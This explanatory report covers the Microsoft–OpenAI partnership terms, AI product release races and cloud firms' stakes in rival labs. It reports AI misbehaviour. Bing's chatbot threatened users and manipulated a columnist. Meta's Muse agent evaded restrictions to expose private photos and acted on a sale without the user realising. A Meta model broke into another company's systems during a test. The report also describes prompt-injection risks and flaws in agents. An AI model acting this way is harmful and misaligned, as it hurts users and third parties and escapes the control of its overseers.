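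### Four versions of the deal

The table gives the main terms of the 2019 and 2023 investments and of the two later agreements. The companies never published the first two contracts in full, so the terms in those rows come from press reports, court evidence and public statements.

| | Money | Exclusivity | Microsoft's rights to the technology | Revenue share | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
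| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | OpenAI rents computing only from Microsoft | Commercial licence to technology from before AGI | None announced; Microsoft's profit on its investment is capped | OpenAI's board decides when the licence stops covering new technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion more | Microsoft is the only cloud company that resells OpenAI's models | Access until 2030, unless OpenAI reaches AGI first | Each company pays the other a share of certain revenue | A declaration of AGI could end access to new models |
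| October 2025 | Stake of about 27 per cent; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure | Developers' access to the models runs only on Azure until AGI | Models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI | OpenAI pays until an expert panel confirms AGI | The panel must verify any declaration |
| April 2026 | No new investment; Microsoft remains a major shareholder | None, though new products normally reach Azure first | Models and products until 2032, without exclusivity | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing | No effect on payments |

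Fortune (2019) described the first deal mainly as a way for Microsoft to gain a prominent cloud customer. The deal also let Microsoft block major decisions at OpenAI's new company on its own, such as a merger or a change of structure. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had put in most of the capital, and Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of it. However, Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company.

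In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose this until January 2023. The $10 billion that followed was conditional on commercial progress, so Microsoft's money had begun to affect OpenAI's priorities. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told staff they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's next investment.

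By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A large financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI making this change by the end of the year. Microsoft used this leverage to obtain rights that the 2019 contract had denied it.

OpenAI (2025) described the resulting agreement, in which Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. That right had replaced its position as sole supplier in January 2025. Microsoft received a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion at the time, access to models built after AGI, and permission to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared AGI, it could not train models above a certain size, but the limit was far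 larger than the systems used for leading models at the time. The agreement also removed the cap on Microsoft's investment returns.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, and Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms, including the definition of AGI, were unchanged. In April they amended those terms, ending Microsoft's exclusive licence and allowing OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud company.

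The partnership change reported in July 2026 was almost certainly the April deal. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the companies as having revised their partnership again, but every term in the article matches the April announcement. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), published the same week, lists only October 2025 and April 2026 as dates when it extended the partnership.

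### How the AGI clause worked

OpenAI's founders had set out to build AGI for the benefit of humanity and did not want a company with ordinary shareholders to control it, so the licence they sold Microsoft excluded AGI. In its simplest form, the AGI clause meant that if OpenAI built a system that met its own definition of AGI and its board declared it to be AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to that system and later ones but keep its rights to earlier models. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says OpenAI insisted on this limit in exchange for letting Microsoft use its technology.

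The concession carried little risk for Microsoft in 2019, when its own head of AI research had recently seen no sign of AGI at OpenAI. The risk became much greater after Microsoft built OpenAI's models into Bing, Office and its programming tools. Those products would still have worked after a declaration of AGI, but Microsoft would have been stuck with older models while OpenAI sold better ones to everybody else. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* describes the clause as the one risk to Microsoft's access, which was otherwise secure until 2030.

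OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is vague, and OpenAI's own board would apply it even though the company stood to gain. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. This test is easier to check than one about human abilities, but it has little to do with intelligence, since a narrow product could earn that much while a very capable system lost money for years.

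OpenAI had the opposite fear, that without the clause its largest investor would have commercial rights to the technology the nonprofit existed to safeguard. The clause let OpenAI threaten to end those rights, but it could hardly act on the threat, because Microsoft supplied much of its computing and could block its restructuring. A disputed declaration would probably have ended in court, leaving OpenAI's other investors unsure what they owned.

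The clause also meant that OpenAI could end Microsoft's access at the moment when it became most valuable. An incumbent can save money by letting a better lab do the research and buying access, but only as long as the lab has to keep selling.

The October 2025 agreement removed most of the danger. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached it, and Microsoft would keep access to new models until 2032 whatever the panel decided. But once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft and sell access to its models through other clouds. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models, would also end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would therefore still have gained financially from reaching AGI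 sooner, while a slow or sceptical panel would have benefited Microsoft.

The April 2026 amendment ended the link between OpenAI's technical progress and its payments to Microsoft. Microsoft announced that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In exchange for giving up the chance that payments would end early, OpenAI got a limit on their total. The Information put the limit at $38 billion, according to GeekWire, and had earlier put the payments at 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. If both figures are right, OpenAI would reach the limit after $190 billion of revenue.

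The software developer Simon Willison and The Verge both read the new wording as the end of the AGI clause. They are right about the payments, which no longer depend on AGI, and the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended no longer exist. The companies did not say what happened to the research rights, so the panel may still have a small role. But neither company now gains or loses much money if a system is called AGI.

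### What Microsoft gained

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. This is the clearest figure for OpenAI's value to Microsoft as a customer. It was about 7 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion, and twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid into OpenAI over seven years.

Most of this money probably comes from renting out computers. OpenAI's revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025, so a 20 per cent share would have brought Microsoft roughly $4 billion to $5 billion that year. The revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing, but the company has to buy chips and electricity before it can rent out computing. Hood's prediction in 2019 that the money would come through Azure was correct, at least for revenue.

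The income is still growing quickly. In the quarter to September 2026 it reached $10 billion, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. This was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has also become very valuable. In January 2023, a memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. By October 2025 the stake was worth about $135 billion on paper, though investment by others has since diluted Microsoft's share to about 25 per cent. Microsoft's reported gains are much smaller because accounting rules do not let it simply record the stake at market value. It reported a pre-tax gain of $6.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. The gain came mainly from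 OpenAI's restructuring rather than from any profit OpenAI had made.

Microsoft gained less from another part of the deal, which for three years made it the only cloud company allowed to sell OpenAI's models to other businesses. *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI’s Technology*, by Muppidi and Holmes, reports that businesses bought more access from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft. This helps explain why Microsoft was willing to give up exclusivity in April 2026. The right, which Microsoft had fought hard for, was worth less to it than OpenAI's own spending on Azure.

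Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's acquisitions and investments, testified in May 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June. That includes the investment itself, data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's models. Muppidi and Holmes estimate that Microsoft earned more than $30 billion in related revenue between 2023 and 2025, so the partnership had not yet paid for itself in cash. But Microsoft could rent many of the same data centres to other customers, and this comparison leaves out the value of its stake in OpenAI.

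### The dependence it took on

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft sold the same system to IBM's competitors and eventually became more powerful than IBM.

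Nadella told the court that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce computing power. He described this as outsourcing much of the core development and taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He therefore wanted Microsoft to have rights to the technology and to keep building its own knowledge.

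Those rights did not cover the people who made the technology. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Much of the staff threatened to leave, and over the weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ them, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella later said the worst outcome would have been if they had gone to a competitor.

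Altman returned within days. Microsoft had no vote on the new board, but Altman asked for its opinion, and Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. That is true, but ignoring him would have been awkward because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and most of its capital.

The financial dependence has since grown. In August 2026 news outlets reported a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI accounted for about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* explains how Bloomberg made the estimate. Microsoft does not publish its AI revenue for the year, but in its March-quarter results Microsoft (2026) said its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, up 123 per cent in a year. Bloomberg assumed that growth continued at that pace and estimated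 AI revenue of about $34 billion for the fiscal year.

An annual rate of $37 billion is $9.25 billion a quarter. Steady growth of 123 per cent a year is about 22 per cent a quarter, so revenue for the fiscal year would total about $34 billion, with quarters of roughly $6.2 billion, $7.6 billion, $9.3 billion and $11.3 billion. Dividing $24.1 billion by that total gives 70 per cent.

The figure for revenue from OpenAI comes from Microsoft's accounts, but the figure for Microsoft's total AI revenue is a guess. If the total was $40 billion, OpenAI's share was 60 per cent, and if it was $30 billion, the share was 80 per cent, so OpenAI provides most of the total in either case. Both calculations assume that Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays it as AI revenue. The rest includes products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which for years ran mainly on OpenAI's models, so the 70 per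 cent figure may understate how much Microsoft's AI business has depended on OpenAI.

A customer this large is also a credit risk. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to three months of bills at the year's average rate. Microsoft normally expects payment within 30 to 60 days. The debt was not necessarily late, because OpenAI's bills were rising quickly and the latest ones were larger than average. But much of Microsoft's expected return now depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Even at $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend the $250 billion it promised in October 2025.

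### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft began preparing an alternative to OpenAI before the contract allowed it to pursue AGI independently. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI. It also paid to license Inflection's technology without buying the company, an arrangement called a licence-and-hire deal.

In November 2025, days after the new agreement with OpenAI, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He said it would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and stay within set limits, with medical diagnosis as one early aim. The name is partly marketing, and every AGI lab says it wants its systems to serve people. The timing is better evidence of Microsoft's aims, because the company adopted the goal of superintelligence as soon as its contract allowed,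 just after using its bargaining power to secure OpenAI's post-AGI models as well. Microsoft had accepted a deal that excluded AGI in 2019, but by 2025 it wanted AGI from both OpenAI and its own team.

In June 2026, Microsoft presented seven models under the name MAI (Microsoft AI) at Build, its annual developer conference. They included its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and others for images, speech and transcription. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) treats them as direct competition for OpenAI.

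So far Microsoft has used them more modestly. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was moving selected features to MAI models where they were cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular place. It was adding its image model to Bing and PowerPoint and testing its transcription model in Teams, its video-meeting software. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of the traffic in Copilot. If Microsoft's general models were as good as theirs, Microsoft would have an obvious reason to use its own more widely, since it would not have to share the income.

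Microsoft also reduces its dependence on OpenAI by buying from Anthropic. With two outside suppliers and some models of its own, it can move work between them if one raises its prices or falls behind. Microsoft owns a stake in Anthropic too, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on it in the June 2026 quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

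Microsoft's own models do not have to be the best to be useful. They give the company a fallback when its licence to OpenAI's technology expires in 2032. Developing them also gives it staff with the expertise it lacked when it struggled to copy BERT. But Microsoft still has to divide its computing power. If it gives more to its own teams, it will have less to rent to OpenAI and other customers, whose payments help to cover the cost of its data centres.

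## How one company's release forces another's

In the autumn of 2022, Google had a chatbot that it would not release, and OpenAI was testing its language model GPT-4. By the end of March 2023, the public could use both companies' systems and a third from Microsoft. The technology had improved a little, but each company's expectations of what its rivals would do next had changed far more. Something similar happened in September 2026 with personal agents, which are programs that do tasks for people such as sending emails or booking travel, although the evidence that one release forced the other is weaker in that case.

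### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, and the company demonstrated Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives refused because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

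After ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed its chance. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean answered that Google had similar technology but had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", because people rely on its answers and a mistake would damage its reputation. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a good chatbot threatened its income from search advertising, an example of what economists call Arrow's replacement effect. That commercial reason no longer applies once another company releases a chatbot.

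OpenAI had also been holding back a model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early the next year. In mid-November its managers told staff to put out a chatbot quickly, using an older model. The New York Times reported that some executives feared a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready. So fear of competition helped produce even the release that started the race. The fear was reasonable, since Anthropic had trained its first Claude model that summer and kept it for research. Anthropic has said that it did not want to speed up a race, but OpenAI's release started one a few months later.

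ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. On 21 December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai had moved teams onto AI products. A month later the newspaper described a Google presentation with plans for more than 20 AI products in 2023. Google planned to create a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take, even though its language model, LaMDA, had not become safer since November.

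Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a new version of Bing built on GPT-4 the next day. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. On 8 February Reuters pointed out a mistake by Bard in a Google advertisement. Bard had credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile took in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 per cent that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion.

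Investors probably took $100 billion off Google's value because it seemed to have fallen behind, rather than because of one wrong fact about astronomy. A thin presentation in Paris the same day did nothing to reassure them. Microsoft's demonstration had also contained errors, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, but the search engineer Dmitri Brereton found them only days later, and Microsoft suffered no comparable fall. The same kind of mistake hurt Google more because it had far more search revenue to lose.

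In long conversations, Bing's chatbot insulted some users and threatened others. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, but it began to relax the limit within days. Microsoft had had some warning. Users in India had complained about a test version's rude replies in late 2022, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without more training.

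Google opened Bard to the public in the US and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested it before the launch had called it "a pathological liar" and asked the company not to release it. Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation team, had changed a risk evaluation in which her staff said Bard was not ready. She said that she had added risks to it and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

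Neither product did lasting damage to its owner or changed the search market much. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, but Google kept about 90% of searches worldwide. With hindsight, Google had time for a few more months of testing. Its managers could not have known that in December 2022, when ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product to date.

### Muse and Dots

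Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw became very popular among AI enthusiasts. Mark Zuckerberg found it exciting but too complicated for most people to set up, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor* (2026). Meta reportedly tried to hire OpenClaw's creator, who joined OpenAI instead. Both companies were therefore interested in the idea months before either had a product based on it.

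Meta already had a working version. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) wrote that staff had used the agent since early that year, and that letting it run unattended in their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". An agent has to read emails and web pages written by strangers, and some of these may contain hidden instructions for it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Meta therefore designed Muse assuming it might be under attack. Each user's agent runs in a sealed-off part of its own virtual computer and never receives the user's real passwords. When it tries to do something in the outside world, a separate program called Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

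Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the company had decided in April to delay the agent's release to make it more secure. He said the extra work had brought it up to "the minimum bar we needed". Earlier reporting doesn't fit this account well. In May, Mann reported in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’* that Meta was still training the agent, known internally as Hatch, and hoped to start internal testing by the end of June. Engadget reported around the same time that the launch would come towards the end of the year. Perhaps the April decision had reset the timetable, or the June target was for testing by more of the staff. But if Meta was still planning in May to launch near the end of the year, it then released Muse early.

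No published document shows what determined the launch date. The Information's *Ai Agent Hatch*, a page of its articles on the agent, lists a 24 August article in which Mann cited internal documents that put the launch within weeks. Meta wanted a new source of income, since Paul reports that it still depended on advertising and expected to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026.

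Muse launched in the US on 8 September, free for basic use and $20 or $100 a month for heavier use. Three days later it was second on Apple's chart (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). On 18 September it passed ChatGPT to become the top free iPhone app in the US (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). By 21 September it had more than 2.5 million downloads, according to a figure from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that CNBC reported and Slashdot repeated (*Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads*, 2026). The chart ranks new downloads, and many people already had ChatGPT on their phones, so Muse was still a much smaller product. But it was Meta's first hit in this race that OpenAI had to take into account.

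OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) called them an answer to Muse. OpenAI must have started work on Dots before Muse came out, because three weeks is very little time to build an agent with its own cloud computer and links to thousands of apps. OpenAI also presented Dots at its annual developer conference, and companies plan such events months ahead. Muse could still have affected when OpenAI announced Dots and how it described them. Internal plans from 2022 show that a rival's release changed Google's behaviour, but no comparable evidence about Dots is public.

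The two companies also took different risks. Meta offered Muse to anyone in the US, while OpenAI began with business customers and subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), a Dot doing research without being asked can only read, not send messages or change anything in connected apps. Purchases need the user's approval. Meanwhile, each company was moving towards the other's customers. On the day OpenAI launched Dots, Meta connected Muse to tools for small businesses.

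OpenAI had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than 24 hours before the launch. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra instead. This is good evidence that a rival's success does not force a company to release every model it has ready. The delay was also a fairly small setback, because OpenAI could still launch the product it wanted to show.

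In the week Muse launched, employees said the agent had gotten around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos after someone asked it to identify toys at a child's birthday party. Later that month, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that an outside researcher had found a way into a user's virtual computer. Meta responded with a clearer warning inside the app.

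Another user, Matt Robb, asked Muse to handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. It agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a collection, all without Robb realising that anyone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that Robb might have unintentionally authorised this earlier, and Meta was investigating. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in November researchers found a chain of flaws that could expose private chats if the agent visited a single malicious web page. The months of extra security work may well have prevented something worse, but they did not stop the kind of attack Meta had designed Muse to withstand.

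### What happens to safety testing

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists race dynamics among the factors that worsen every AI risk, because companies feel pressure to release systems before testing them properly. This is plausible but hard to document, because companies rarely publish how long they tested a model, and a short test may be efficient rather than rushed.

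The most direct case of a rival's timetable affecting safety tests is from May 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had to fit its main tests into about a week. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

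In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation justifies shorter testing when the tests repeat a known list of questions, but much less convincingly when they depend on slow exploration like that which found the problems in GPT-4.

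The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, but METR, an independent group that tests AI models, made a similar complaint openly. It wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with limited access, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

Safety reports also came late. TechCrunch, a technology news site, followed several such cases in 2025.

| Model | Public release | Safety report | The company's explanation |
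|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, in brief | The release was experimental, and Google had already done safety tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch, and none planned | The model was not at the frontier |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | A safety adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

When a company publishes its report late, outsiders cannot check its tests while the model is new, though the company may still have run them. Google's explanation is the least convincing of the three, because it had made the "experimental" model available to ordinary users within days. OpenAI had a better argument, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than models it had already assessed, but OpenAI itself decided what counted as a frontier model.

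In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety report for Claude Opus 4.6 that engineers under time pressure had used the model to fix the software for testing it. A misaligned model could in principle tamper with its own tests this way. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, and there was no sign of tampering. OpenAI released a competing coding model on the same day.

Meta had an incident of its own in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a contractor gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta disclosed the incident one day after launching Muse Code, its first coding agent. The timing doesn't show that Meta kept quiet to protect the launch, though it looks bad. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse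 Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety, though it had increased its safety spending. Several other leading labs had paused some work.

The pressure continues after a product is released. Paul reports that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40 per cent in a year, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and that staff were spending 70 per cent more time dealing with them. That leaves engineers less time to test the next product.

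### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The large labs have published policies listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will require if a model has them. Some of these policies let a company lower its requirements in response to what a competitor does.

OpenAI added such a provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

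Anthropic had a similar escape clause in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. Anthropic wrote that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the company's promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate protections for them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

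Google's version is the vaguest. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 stated that the company's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, Google did not say there how far it might lower its protections or promise to announce any reduction.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from one company's unprotected model, blocking the same help in another model prevents little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. An agent that gives away its user's address is no less harmful because a competing agent does the same, and each additional system that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger.

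OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's prevents two companies with this rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other. But a third company with no such rule can release a poorly protected model, which would allow both of them to weaken their safeguards almost to its level. The least careful competitor would then set the standard for everyone, even if most of the industry didn't want it to.

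### Meta's delay and Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg thinks competition instead gives labs a strong incentive to make their models follow people's wishes. In a post on 15 September 2026, during a debate about whether the industry should slow down, he wrote that customers "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him offering Muse as proof, since Meta had delayed it over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same.

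Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports two further arguments he made: companies face heavy legal liability if their models cause harm, and trust is becoming the quality that distinguishes one agent from another, so a lab that neglects it will fall behind. The argument about trust has some merit, because an agent needs access to a person's email and payments to be of much use, and people can refuse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives also raised the opposite problem, that users who have to approve every small action start approving without reading. A company selling an agent has good reason to solve both problems.

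The delay is weaker evidence than Zuckerberg suggests. In April 2026 no large competitor had a personal agent for ordinary consumers that was winning customers from Meta, and OpenClaw was too difficult for most consumers. Meta lost some time by waiting, but probably not many users. Google was in much the same position with LaMDA in 2021 and held it back until ChatGPT came out. A delay after OpenAI had launched Dots and Dots had topped the charts would have been a harder test.

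Customers did not obviously punish Muse either. Reuters described the leaked photos on launch day, and ten days later Muse was the most downloaded free app on American iPhones. Downloads are a poor measure of trust, since people can install an agent and give it access to almost nothing. A much better measure would be how many users connected their email and how many disconnected it after the September reports.

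Customers also react mostly to harm that they can see and that affects them. The company that Meta's model broke into during testing was not a Muse customer. Amazon was not one either, but it had a kind of power over AI companies that few outsiders have. It blocked Muse from shopping on its site, on the grounds that the agent did not identify itself properly, and was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

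Zuckerberg's support for outside testing partly answers this objection. He called it "industry best practice" and wanted more independent evaluators. Muse shows that the value of such testing depends heavily on when evaluators get access. Meta invited selected researchers to look for flaws before the launch, but opened the programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, on the day the public started using the product.

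## Amazon and Google: cloud companies that fund rival labs

Companies that race each other to release AI products often rent computers from the same supplier. Amazon (2026) listed Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had recently signed new agreements with its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic while building models that compete with theirs. Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic, although its own lab, DeepMind, develops Gemini to compete with Anthropic's Claude.

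### Why fund a competitor

A company that wants Claude and cannot get it from AWS may move to Microsoft or Google and take its databases with it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several of them (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Amazon sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. If Jassy is right, stocking every good model matters more to Amazon than owning the best one.

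A cloud company also recovers part of any sale it loses to a lab that it hosts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. When a customer picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but could recover up to about half of the money if Claude runs entirely on Google's chips.

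Amazon and Google began buying shares in Anthropic largely to win it as a customer. In February 2023, after Google reportedly invested about $300 million, Anthropic named Google its preferred cloud provider. In September, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic made AWS its primary provider. Google promised up to $2 billion the next month.

Amazon also needed a demanding customer for Trainium, the AI chip it designs to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, so buyers had little reason to be the first to switch. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon said engineers at the two companies were in contact almost daily about improving them and designing new ones. Kevin Scott had wanted the same kind of help for Azure when he argued for Microsoft's OpenAI deal.

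### The current terms

| | Investment | Lab's promised spending | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026; up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion on AWS, May 2026 to April 2036 | 14.7 per cent after the share sale, or 23.8 per cent if Amazon converts all its notes |
| Google in Anthropic | Up to $40 billion pledged in 2026, on top of earlier investments | $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years | 13.7 per cent after the share sale |
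| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion at first; $35 billion more if certain conditions are met | $100 billion on AWS over eight years, added to a $38 billion deal from 2025 | About 6 per cent at the 2026 valuation, if Amazon pays in full |

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In April 2026 it said it would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, tied to commercial milestones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports, based on Amazon's accounts, that Amazon had invested $5 billion of that $20 billion by the end of June.

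Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon's convertible notes turn into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Its earliest notes had grown about 40-fold in value and its later ones about 16-fold. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) put the two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion, including about $260 billion in paper profit. Their combined 28.4 per cent stake would be worth $426 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, so that valuation probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

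*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google also agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the public sale. EconoTimes reports that this purchase reduces the amount left under a linked financing agreement, so it is probably part of the $40 billion. inter.capital describes an April 2026 deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for enough of Google's TPU chips to use about 3.5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of three or four large nuclear reactors.

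Microsoft and Nvidia also own stakes in Anthropic. Both joined a group of suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares, with Nvidia buying $10 billion.

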